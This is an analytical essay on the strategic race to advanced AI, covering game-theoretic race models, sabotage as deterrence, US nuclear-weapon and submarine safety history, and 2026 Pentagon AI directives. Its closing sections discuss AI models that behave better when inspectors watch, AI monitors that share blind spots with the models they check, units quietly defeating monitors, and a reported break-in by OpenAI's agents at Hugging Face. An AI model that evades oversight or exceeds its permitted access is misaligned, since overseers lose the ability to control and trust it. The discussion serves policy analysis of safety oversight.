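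*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, leaves open how countries weigh winning the race against its dangers. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war. A country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is below one half.

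The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2, a country that accelerates against a baseline rival gains 18 before subtracting c. If c is 10, it will accelerate whatever its rival does. If c is 25, it prefers the baseline pace as long as its rival keeps to it too, so the race is a coordination game.

Mutual acceleration is always stable in this model because both countries suffer the shared harm as soon as either accelerates, even if the more cautious one finishes first. A careful country therefore cannot reduce the danger by winning, as it can in the two-state example, where care is sometimes the best response to a careless rival. The RAND assumption suits a danger such as war between the rivals better than it suits loss of control, because a careful country that builds the first AGI may avoid the failure that its rival's system would have caused.

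Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, in which AGI could arrive in any round. Until it arrives, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. In the example with c at 10, accelerating has a net gain of 8. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and each country sticks to one pace, mutual caution is stable when it earns a country at least 0.9 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, caution has to earn 8 more per round. Alignment could provide some of that extra return by producing systems that officers trust and use fully. But these returns matter less when countries expect AGI soon.

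*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two states to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. Each state chooses either to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to do what the paper calls pausing, which carries no such risk. A pausing state can still win, so pausing is more like accepting the full alignment tax than like stopping.

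A state gains 1 if it wins safely and loses C in a catastrophe, where C can be far greater than 1. If its rival wins safely, the state loses W, the winner's advantage. The table gives the values of C, calculated from the paper's formulas, at which two equal states change their behaviour. The uncertainty figure measures how unsure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | C at which mutual pausing becomes stable | C at which pausing is best even if the rival races |
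|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, a state that thinks catastrophe is five times as bad as victory is good will pause if it trusts its rival to do the same, and race otherwise. Greater uncertainty makes pausing easier, because racing is less likely to decide who wins. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes pausing easier, and there are reasons to doubt that the advantage would be total. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. It also cites analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

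Unequal rivals can behave very differently. Suppose one state has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and conditions are otherwise the same as in the top row. The leader will pause even against a racing rival once C reaches about 1.4, but the laggard will keep racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the laggard races.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful. Their evidence includes the international AI safety summits and President Biden's executive order on AI. The next administration revoked that order, which weakens the argument because it suggests that governments' concern can also fade.

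In other 2026 models, rivals can watch each other and adjust their speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. When AI gets ahead of safety, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is low, they always race. If it is high, restraint is stable but racing is not. In between, both racing and restraint are stable.

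In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can work because a firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival races ahead. Hidden capabilities make this harder, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely, but racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But the firms in their model both profit when they advance together, while two armies that care only about the gap between them would gain nothing from doing so. The results may therefore need changes before they fit states.

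*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for developers to hurry. Each developer wants to win, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. In Gan's illustrative case, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a combined 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit, they take 69 months and the risk is 4.1%.

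Ending the companies' competition for the prize removes over 90% of the difference in risk by itself. That figure depends on which reason Gan removes first, and averages 65% over both orders. It also depends on the racing speed Gan assumed when setting the strength of the competition.

In the paper's model, raising the alignment tax by requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, lowers the racing risk from 75% to 53.6%. The speed limit lowers it much more, because most of the benefit in the model comes from having more time to learn. A state could therefore spend generously on alignment research and still be careless if it refused to accept delay. Unilateral restraint also achieves little, because rivals slow down only partly in response.

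### Would a state that believes in the danger still race?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumption used to justify a race to superintelligence also implies that winning would be dangerous. Advocates of a race assume that the first superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage. A system that powerful could overpower any military, including its owner's, so losing control of it would be catastrophic for the owner. Such an advantage would probably also require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop methods of control.

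They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Neither state wants to race unless it expects the other to, so a reliable way to verify restraint could prevent the race.

This removes the temptation to exploit a careful rival, but a state can still fear that its rival will be careless. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States refrains, which it considers as bad as losing control. If the United States puts survival first, it will build, because building carries the lower risk.

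Once a state has decided to build advanced AI, it still has to choose how careful to be. Suppose it considers a rival's victory as bad as losing control of its own AI. Careful development has a 10% risk of losing control, while careless development has a 25% risk but guarantees finishing first. If being careful gives the rival a probability q of winning, the total risk is q + 0.1(1 − q), which is below 25% only when q is less than one in six. A state can therefore take the danger of AI completely seriously and still skimp on safety, if the alignment tax slows it down enough to push q above that threshold.

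The argument is weaker for governments that doubt the danger. It also matters whether rivals agree on how close the race is. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. Each might then believe it is the one that can't risk a delay.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if a state pursued AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on its data centres. The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that expects sabotage has less to gain from starting a race.

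In the two-state example, sabotage could make mutual care stable. Suppose e = 1 and a careless state would always beat a careful one if nobody interfered. If careful states stop at least a quarter of careless projects and then win the race themselves, p falls to 3/4 or lower, and mutual care becomes stable. If they stop a third, care is the best choice whatever the rival does.

The threat of sabotage only encourages safety if it is aimed at careless projects. A state that fears domination has just as much reason to attack a rival's well-aligned system, and perhaps more, because the rival could rely on it. Careful projects also take longer, which gives saboteurs more time to stop them. Suppose sabotage has a 5% chance of stopping a project in any month. A careless project that takes 10 months has about a 60% chance of surviving, while a careful one that takes 13 months has about a 51% chance.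 Indiscriminate sabotage therefore adds to the alignment tax.

A threatened state can also hide its project, which makes outside safety review harder. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a project this large could stay secret, given its energy use, supply chains and staff. They regard the threat of attack as a separate danger of racing, and cite a war game in which states that fell behind regularly resorted to military conflict.

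Sabotage would do more for alignment if states attacked only projects they couldn't verify as safe. Each state would then have a reason to admit inspectors and fund the work they wanted to see. But states would also have to tolerate a rival's superintelligence once they were satisfied it was under control, and few would if they thought it could defeat them. A more plausible bargain would limit how fast both sides advance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models verified restraint between two countries. It links deterrence to the time available for responding to a violation, and lists verified safety research among the things that extend that time.

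## What inside governments and militaries works for or against safety?

Officials and military officers make a state's choices in an AI race, and each of them has a budget, a career and a limited time in the job. Models of the race leave this out because they treat each state as a single player. Company executives have different incentives, which come from investors, customers and courts, so a state program could be more or less careful than a company in the same race.

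Militaries have long weighed safer equipment against range, readiness and time. Three American cases are especially useful because outsiders know something about the trade-offs: the explosive in a submarine-launched warhead, the locks on nuclear weapons in Europe, and the certification of submarines.

### How a state program differs from a company

A secret program has few of the critics that a company's product has, such as customers, rivals, journalists and former employees. People who know the program's faults may go to prison for discussing them. The secrecy can also outlast the program. After the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy's inquiry collected more than 1,700 pages of testimony. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, volunteers studying the sinking had little material until September 2020, when a lawsuit forced the Navy to start releasing the records.

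Courts put less pressure on a military than on a company. Members of the US armed forces generally cannot sue the government for injuries from their service. A contractor can also defeat many claims about a faulty design if it followed the government's precise specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew of.

Militaries reward officers for delivering systems and often move them to new posts. Suppose the convoy planner from the earlier example has a 10% chance of causing a serious failure over ten years, and the officer who fields it leaves after two. The chance that it fails before then is only about 2%, but the three months saved by skipping alignment tests will appear in the officer's next evaluation. Elected leaders have a similar reason to prefer early results. Company executives also move on, but investors who discover a hidden fault can sell their shares at once, which gives the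 owners some reason to consider long-term risks.

Safety offices may report to the people they are supposed to check. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), written by an expert panel under the physicist Sidney Drell, found this problem in the American nuclear arsenal. The service that would use a weapon always chaired the two groups that reviewed it, and most of their members were usually its officers or civilians who reported to it. A one-star admiral chaired a higher safety committee that included two-star members. The panel called this a "career threatening" conflict of interest.

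Other features of a state program favour safety. A military has no quarterly sales targets, so it can in principle spend years on testing, and militaries have traditionally done so. Khlaaf and West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point to MIL-STD-882, the US military standard for eliminating hazards where possible and minimising the rest. They trace modern risk analysis to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and then on nuclear power. Starr proposed that a nuclear plant should expose nobody to more than a 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death, and that designers should aim for 1 in 100 million. He developed these methods during the nuclear arms race, so a race does not automatically end careful engineering.

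Khlaaf and West argue that AI's promoters now use a supposed race with China to justify dropping such standards. The standards can't make a system safer if officials decline to apply them to it.

A chain of command can also make one identifiable person responsible for each decision, and a government has a duty to everyone an accident might harm, including people who could never sue a company. How much weight an agency gives that duty depends on its job. In the 1980s, the Energy Department, the civilian agency that built American warheads, officially gave public health and safety "paramount concern". The Pentagon, which would use the warheads, aimed for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", wording that put military needs ahead of safety.

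Starr also thought that militaries and autocracies look mainly at the total harm to society, while democracies give extra weight to how much falls on any one person. If only the total matters, one person disabled for a year is no worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. A military that reasons this way might tolerate a small but steady number of AI accidents among its own troops, yet spend heavily to prevent a failure that could cripple its forces.

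### A safer explosive for the W88 warhead

In a nuclear warhead, ordinary explosive surrounds a plutonium core and crushes it to start the nuclear reaction. If an accident sets off the explosive, it can scatter plutonium without causing a nuclear blast. Drell's panel estimated that one warhead could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, at a clean-up cost of half a billion dollars or more.

By 1979 the United States had an alternative to conventional high explosive, called insensitive high explosive. An impact at about 100 miles per hour can detonate the conventional kind, while the insensitive kind needs an impact at 1,200 or more. But a designer needs about one and a half times the weight of insensitive explosive to get the same energy.

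In 1983 the Navy had to choose an explosive for the W88, a new warhead for its Trident II missile. It wanted each missile to carry eight W88s at maximum range, and the missile had to fit inside a launch tube of fixed size. According to the House Armed Services Committee's panel, using insensitive explosive would have meant accepting a modest cut in each warhead's yield, losing perhaps 10% of the missile's range, or carrying seven warheads instead of eight.

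The Navy kept the conventional explosive for the sake of longer missile range, which let a submarine threaten more targets and hide in more of the ocean. The Navy also judged that the safer, insensitive explosive would bring almost no benefit, because its missiles were kept at sea or at isolated bases. Official policy permitted this choice. The Pentagon and the Energy Department had agreed to use insensitive explosive in new weapons unless design and operational requirements made the conventional kind necessary, and the Navy decided that they did.

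The missile's layout added to the danger. To save space, its designers placed the warheads in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor, which burned a propellant that could detonate. If a crew dropped a missile while loading it, the motor might explode and set off the warheads beside it. Using a propellant that was very hard to detonate would have reduced the range by less than 4%.

That figure understates the military disadvantage, because the area where a submarine can hide shrinks faster than the missile's range. The physicist John Harvey and his colleague Stefan Michalowski estimated that the safer propellant would shrink the patrol area by 8 to 13%, according to the Stanford University News Service. They also found that removing one of the eight warheads would restore all the lost range.

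Drell's panel found that nobody had enough data to say how well the W88 warhead and its missile met modern safety standards, and it asked for a national review of whether to redesign them. More generally, it wanted officials to demand proof that a weapon was safe, rather than accept a lack of evidence that it was dangerous, as they had before. The panel had good reason to distrust earlier reassurances, because in the previous three years, new three-dimensional computer simulations had shown that some warheads in the arsenal were more likely to produce an accidental nuclear detonation than two-dimensional simulations had suggested.

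A redesign would have been expensive by then. Harvey and Michalowski (1994), in *Nuclear weapons safety*, priced the options at $1.8 billion to $5 billion, with delays of two to five years. They estimated that an accident releasing 10 kilograms of plutonium at one of the two Trident bases, near Seattle and Jacksonville, would cause 20 to 3,000 extra cancer deaths over 30 years. They concluded that a safer missile would perform nearly as well, especially if arms treaties reduced the number of warheads on each one.

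Whether the redesign was worth the money depends on which losses the Navy counts. Suppose it cost $3 billion and was certain to prevent an accident, and that an accident would do $10 billion of damage. The redesign would then pay for itself only if the chance of an accident over the missile's life was above 30%, which is implausibly high. But Harvey and Michalowski thought public anger after an accident could end the Trident program. If the Navy valued the program at $100 billion, the break-even risk would fall below 3%. A military that counts the political consequences of an accident therefore has a much stronger reason to pay for safety than one that counts only the direct damage.

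The Navy never switched to insensitive explosive, even after its original reason for refusing had weakened. *Take your pick* (Physics Today, 2020) reports that each Trident II now carries four or five warheads, which leaves room for a bulkier design. When the Navy considered replacing the W88's ageing explosive in 2014, Vice Admiral Terry Benedict said the replacement would not be insensitive. Jacobson (2014), in *Nuclear Weapons Council Debating Expanding Scope of W88 Alt 370*, quotes Benedict on the budget: "It's near-term cost versus long-term cost." A military still has to stay within its annual budget, even though it may have no quarterly revenue to worry about.

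The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which now builds the warheads, finished the last upgraded W88 in December 2025, with fresh conventional explosive. The W88's planned successor, the W93, will have insensitive explosive, according to The Washington Times (2024). NNSA (2025) expects the first W93 in the early to mid-2030s, about half a century after the Navy's original choice.

One can reasonably argue that the Navy was right to refuse an expensive redesign after adopting a cheap fix that removed much of the risk. Drell's panel had noted that the danger of a loading accident would disappear if crews attached the warheads after the missile was in its tube, and the Navy adopted that procedure for Trident II. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* judged that new handling procedures and the retirement of old weapons had mostly resolved the panel's concerns. By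 then Drell no longer thought that redesigning the nuclear parts of warheads for safety was worth the harm to reliability and arms control.

The W88's accident-free record adds little to that defence. Even if the risk of an accident were as high as 1% a year, the Navy would have had about a 69% chance of avoiding one between 1988, when the warhead entered service, and 2025.

Other American nuclear weapons also went years without available safety improvements. In 1972 engineers at Sandia National Laboratory developed an electrical safety system that keeps stray current from arming a warhead. It has two switches, called strong links, each with less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of closing by accident. If they fail independently, the chance of both closing is below one in a million, the limit the Pentagon had set in 1968. The House Armed Services Committee's panel described the system as relatively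 simple and inexpensive, yet only 52% of American nuclear weapons had it at the start of 1990. The stockpile improvement budget had favoured new weapons, and many of the old ones had yet to be replaced.

The SRAM-A, a missile that bombers carried while on alert, was one of the weapons without it. From 1974 on, people repeatedly warned that a fire or crash on the runway could scatter the missile's plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took it off alert bombers in June 1990, after the concern became public. A company can hide a warning too, but keeping this one from customers and courts for 16 years would have been harder.

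### Locks on nuclear weapons in Europe

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. Nuclear planners face a dilemma they call "always/never", because a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise. The lock makes unauthorised use harder, but it adds a step that could fail or cause delay in a war.

When officials considered putting such locks on American weapons in Europe, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected. They argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and that the weapons were already safe enough given what the military needed from them. Engineers at Sandia had first called the device a "prescribed action link". The device's backers hoped that "permissive", which sounded less restrictive, would placate the military.

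President Kennedy imposed the locks anyway. According to the National Security Archive, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted shipments of nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. American officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon, or that someone might make a "psychotic attempt to fire one". In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those that American forces held. Nine months later, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work priority over almost everything else.

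Kennedy's method probably mattered as much as his rank. He stopped the shipments, which gave the military a reason not to delay, since it could not get more weapons into Europe until it accepted the locks. He also proposed paying for the locks with extra money for the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the warheads, so the services had less reason to fear that the locks would take funding from their own equipment.

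The locks protected Kennedy's authority. A president gains from a device that prevents a distant commander or an ally from starting a nuclear war, while the commander gets only the inconvenience. AI could divide a government in the same way. A head of state might want systems that nobody else can redirect, while field units resent the checks. But a lock protects against misuse by whoever is holding the weapon, so Kennedy's insistence on it doesn't show that a leader would insist as readily on finding out whether a machine had learned the wrong goal.

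A military can install a safeguard and then defeat it. A unit that finds an AI monitor annoying, for example, could leave it running but set the alarm threshold so high that it never goes off. AMU Edge reports a similar case, a claim by former launch officer Bruce Blair that the US Strategic Air Command set the launch codes for all its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that crews could fire faster. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code, and because the claim remains in dispute, it is weak evidence about military behaviour. Even if Blair was right, the zeros would not have violated Kennedy's 1962 order, which covered weapons in NATO commands and not missiles in American silos.

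### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963, the USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the northeastern United States, killing all 129 people on board. It was the first of a new class of fast, quiet, deep-diving nuclear submarines. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best account of the cause. The Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, under orders not to delay the ship. About 14% of those tested were substandard, which implied more than 400 bad joints on the whole submarine.

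The Navy believes that at least one joint failed at depth and flooded the engine room. Spray caused short circuits, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost power. The crew could not empty the ballast tanks to surface, apparently because ice had blocked the air pipes.

In this case the Navy immediately restricted the diving depth of all its submarines, giving up a military advantage, until it understood what had happened. Within two months it created SUBSAFE, a program with the narrow purpose of keeping water out of submarines and bringing them back to the surface if water gets in.

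SUBSAFE begins with a map of every part that matters for that purpose. Anyone who works on one of those parts must leave signed records of the materials, the welding and the tests. If the records are missing, the Navy will not certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Anyone who opens a certified part for repairs must document the work and restore the part to its certified condition. Drell's panel wanted the same burden of proof for nuclear weapons 27 years later.

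Before sea trials, the program manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, presents the evidence to a senior officer. Representatives of a separate engineering authority and a separate safety office attend, and any of the three can stop the certification until someone resolves the problem. They review the submarine again after the trials.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost only the USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men and did not have SUBSAFE certification. Sullivan said the evidence indicated SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. But the Naval Sea Systems Command, which runs SUBSAFE, says the cause is unknown, and if so, it is hard to be confident about what would have saved the submarine.

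The comparison somewhat overstates the program's effect. Thirteen of the 16 losses happened before the end of the Second World War, and several followed collisions, which SUBSAFE does not try to prevent. The Navy lost three submarines in the 18 years after the war, and at that rate it would have lost about ten more between 1963 and 2026. The improvement is still large, though better designs, better training and changes in the size of the fleet may explain part of it.

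SUBSAFE also weakened over time. After a string of faults in the mid-1980s, senior reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had set up its independent safety office only in September 1985. To remind staff of the danger, it now makes them watch a film about the Thresher every year and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

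### Why the outcomes differed

| Measure | Who pressed for it | Main cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitive explosive in the W88 | A Senate committee, then Drell's panel | About 10% of range, or one warhead in eight; later, billions for a redesign | The Navy declined |
| Electrical safety system | Weapons engineers and review panels | Small | In about half the arsenal after 18 years |
| Locks in Europe | The president | Possible delay in wartime, and new money | Highest national priority within a year |
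| SUBSAFE | The Navy, after 129 deaths | Diving depth for a time, then permanent inspections | Still in force |

Safety measures did not spread quickly just because they were cheap. The electrical safety system was cheap but spread slowly, while SUBSAFE was adopted even though it imposed a permanent burden on every shipyard that worked on submarines. Cost seems to have mattered most once someone was already demanding a change. After the Drell report, the Navy accepted a new loading procedure but turned down a redesign.

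Visible disasters help improve safety. They led to SUBSAFE and changed how the Air Force handled nuclear weapons. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed and scattered plutonium in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and the United States stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert that year. But a disaster isn't always necessary. Kennedy acted on the locks before any ally had stolen a weapon, and public disclosure was enough to ground the SRAM-A.

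Civilian authority worked when civilians could withhold something the military wanted, as Kennedy could by stopping the shipments. Drell's panel could only make recommendations, and the civilian post whose holder should have argued for safety inside the Energy Department had been empty or temporarily filled for over three years. Civilian leaders are not always cautious themselves, and they had approved the budgets that put new weapons ahead of repairs to old ones.

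SUBSAFE had gone 22 years without losing a certified submarine before the Navy created a separate safety office, so an independent certifier explains less of the program's early success than one might expect. But the Navy had audited its shipyards from the start. The reviews of the 1980s suggest that independence matters more later, when memories of the disaster fade and people start to relax the rules. The office is part of the Navy but independent of the managers who have to deliver submarines on time, which may be the kind of independence that matters most.

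The cases also differ in who bears the risk. A submarine that floods kills its own crew, and many of the designers and senior managers join its sea trials. Flooding also ends the submarine's mission, so the inspections give the Navy a more useful weapon. Insensitive explosive would not have made the W88 more useful in a war, and many of the people it would have protected lived near the bases and had no say in the design. This difference in who benefits could explain the contrast between the W88 and SUBSAFE at least as well as the disaster does. Four cases from one country are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

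### Where AI is different

Like SUBSAFE, alignment can make a system more useful to its owner, which gives the owner an incentive to invest in it. Fear of losing control could add to that incentive. But AI is a harder case than a submarine or a warhead in several other ways.

Signed test records would be much weaker evidence for an AI system than for a pipe weld, because a model, unlike a weld, may behave better when inspectors are watching.

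Engineers could also identify the parts of a submarine that keep the water out, but nobody can yet identify the parts of a large AI model that keep it obedient. A certifier therefore cannot inspect only those parts, and a rule like SUBSAFE's for repairs would require a full new round of tests after each update.

The calculations that made nuclear weapons look safe are difficult to repeat for AI. The chance that two strong links both fail is put at one in a million because each needs a different physical event to close it. Suppose an AI system attempts something harmful in 1 task out of 1,000, and an AI monitor misses 1 harmful act in 1,000. If the failures are independent, one harmful act gets through in every million tasks. But if the monitor is built from the same model and shares its blind spots, it might miss half of the attempts, which would let through one harmful act in every 2,000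 tasks.

Certification also takes up a smaller share of a system's life when the system lasts longer. Three months of checks take up less than 1% of the life of a submarine that serves for 30 years, but a quarter of the life of a model that the military will replace in a year. A navy that accepts long checks on its submarines may therefore be much less willing to wait for checks on its software.

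Finally, the sinking of the Thresher was unmistakable, but bad advice from a misaligned system in a war may pass for an ordinary mistake. A severe loss of control might be obvious, but it could also be too destructive for anyone to learn from. The most useful accidents would be small and public, like the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which came shortly before the company's first pause. If a military's agents did the same on a classified network, its commanders could hide it even from the officials with the power to demand a change.

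## What has the United States told its military to put first?

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told the US armed forces to accept "imperfect alignment" to move faster on AI. In June President Trump ordered the same forces to make sure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A military with enough testers could follow both orders, but Hegseth had already cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office roughly in half.

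### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth gave his order in a memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made a vendor's ability to meet that schedule a primary criterion for future purchases.

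He had a real problem to solve, because officials can take 12 to 18 months to certify that a system is secure enough for a government network (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). If time horizons double every 110 days, as METR found, a model that has waited a year for approval has about a tenth of the newest model's time horizon. Even at half that pace, it has about a third.

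Paperwork causes most of this loss, so the Pentagon could recover most of it without giving up tests. At METR's pace, a model that enters service after 60 days has 68% of the newest model's time horizon, and one that enters after 30 days has 83%. A military could spend the second month on alignment tests and still be far better off than after a year's wait.

Hegseth ordered a Barrier Removal Board to meet monthly, with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of "blockers" includes test and evaluation, along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. The Board can therefore waive a safety test unless Congress has required it by law. Hegseth also asked staff to judge risks "as if we were at war".

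Under Hegseth's memo, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office tracks how quickly projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and it ranks many of them by speed and impact. The memo has no separate measure of how often a system fails or exceeds its orders. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Anyone who refuses the office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days, whereas under SUBSAFE the burden of proof falls on the people who want to take the submarine to sea.

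The memo's other primary criterion for buying a model is "objectivity", meaning freedom from what Hegseth called ideological "tuning". He also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services, so that vendors could not add their own restrictions.

### What did "imperfect alignment" mean?

Hegseth did not define alignment. He may have meant agreement between offices, programs and policies, in which case he was telling commanders to go ahead without waiting for every part of the bureaucracy to agree. Elsewhere in the memo he describes his order as "aligned with" the administration's AI plan and tells staff to make sure existing guidance "aligns with" his directives. The disputed sentence also comes in a paragraph about adoption rates, just before an order to measure deployment speed.

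He may instead have meant the technical problem of making AI pursue what its operators intend. That is the usual meaning of "alignment" in AI, and the memo's next paragraph is about frontier models. He could also have meant alignment with the values of a vendor or a previous administration, since he later dismisses earlier ideas of responsible AI as "utopian idealism". In that case, he was mainly rejecting social alignment.

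The memo's wording slightly favours the bureaucratic reading but doesn't rule out the technical one. If Hegseth meant technical alignment, he openly told his commanders to skimp on it when it would slow them down. If he didn't, he ordered AI agents for tasks ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" without mentioning the danger of misalignment, at least outside the memo's classified annex. Either way, he treated testing as a possible blocker.

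The technical claim could be correct. No developer can promise perfect alignment, so a military that insisted on it would never field an AI system. But in the earlier example of two bitter rivals, carelessness was worthwhile only when it greatly improved the chance of winning. Hegseth did not estimate the military value of a faster start or the danger of a misaligned system, so commanders cannot tell from his memo when a delay is worth it.

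### Trump's assurance standard

Trump's order of 5 June, which the White House published as NSPM-11, comes closer to requiring alignment. It covers every AI system that national security agencies adopt, and two of the four properties it requires, steerability and controllability, bear directly on misalignment. But steerability is only the ability to shape a system's behaviour, so an agency could show that its engineers can change how a model behaves without showing that the model behaves the same way when it isn't being monitored.

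Several orders support the standard. Trump told agencies to prioritize research on all four properties and to plan a range where they could test AI for national security uses. He gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI, along with a joint strategy for managing its risks. Some of this material may remain classified.

Nguyen and Horowitz both find merit in the approach in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. Under President Biden, a civilian standards body tested frontier models on a voluntary basis. Trump brought testing inside the national security agencies and made assurance a condition of contracts. This gives the agencies more leverage over vendors, but Nguyen acknowledges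 that the value of a standard depends on the means of verifying it.

Kane and Chaudhry object that Trump named no office to provide this assurance and directed no funding to it. Trump did assign Hegseth, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence to write test methods. But he did not name an office that must apply those methods and can stop a system that fails, as any of the three parties to a SUBSAFE certification can.

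The objection about money is stronger. In his January memo, Hegseth identified money for acceleration, from a large 2025 spending law and a special reserve, but neither he nor Trump identified any for assurance. Trump's condition that the work be "subject to the availability of appropriations" does not support the objection, because it applies to the whole memorandum, including the orders to adopt AI faster.

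Trump also required agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially alter a system the military depends on without the government's approval. This protects troops from a vendor switching off their software during a battle. It also means a vendor that discovers a hidden fault in a deployed model needs permission to correct or withdraw the model. The military would need to judge the vendor's warning quickly, which takes the same expertise as testing the model.

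Companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies are to lose their contracts. Nguyen and Horowitz connect this clause to Anthropic's limits on use, but the assurance standard is also one of those policies. On the wording alone, an agency could end a vendor's contract if tests showed that its models kept disobeying orders.

Observers disagree about how much Trump changed. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change from Biden's memorandum, particularly in holding commanders responsible for how they use AI, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. Small Wars Journal notes that Trump dropped Biden's requirement for several layers of review before deployment. Losing those reviews probably matters more for alignment than what stayed the same, because a commander can accept responsibility for a system without being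 able to detect its faults.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The 2023 version calls for realistic testing and for senior officials to review certain weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. Those requirements still apply until Hegseth replaces them or someone waives them, so the delay doesn't necessarily make the weapons less safe.

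The revision could greatly affect software that chooses targets but does not fire. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the entire chain of AI software, from reading sensors to deciding when to strike, as a weapon system. That would bring targeting software under rules usually associated with drones and missiles. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions over a full rewrite, and warns that people confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", which could lead to dangerous oversights.

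In the autumn, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command that would use such weapons, and two months later Pentagon officials set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Who tests the systems?

Two Pentagon offices might check whether AI meets Trump's standard, but Kane and Chaudhry think neither is able to. One is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which tests weapons independently of the people who buy them. Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025 and allowed seven days for the change. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

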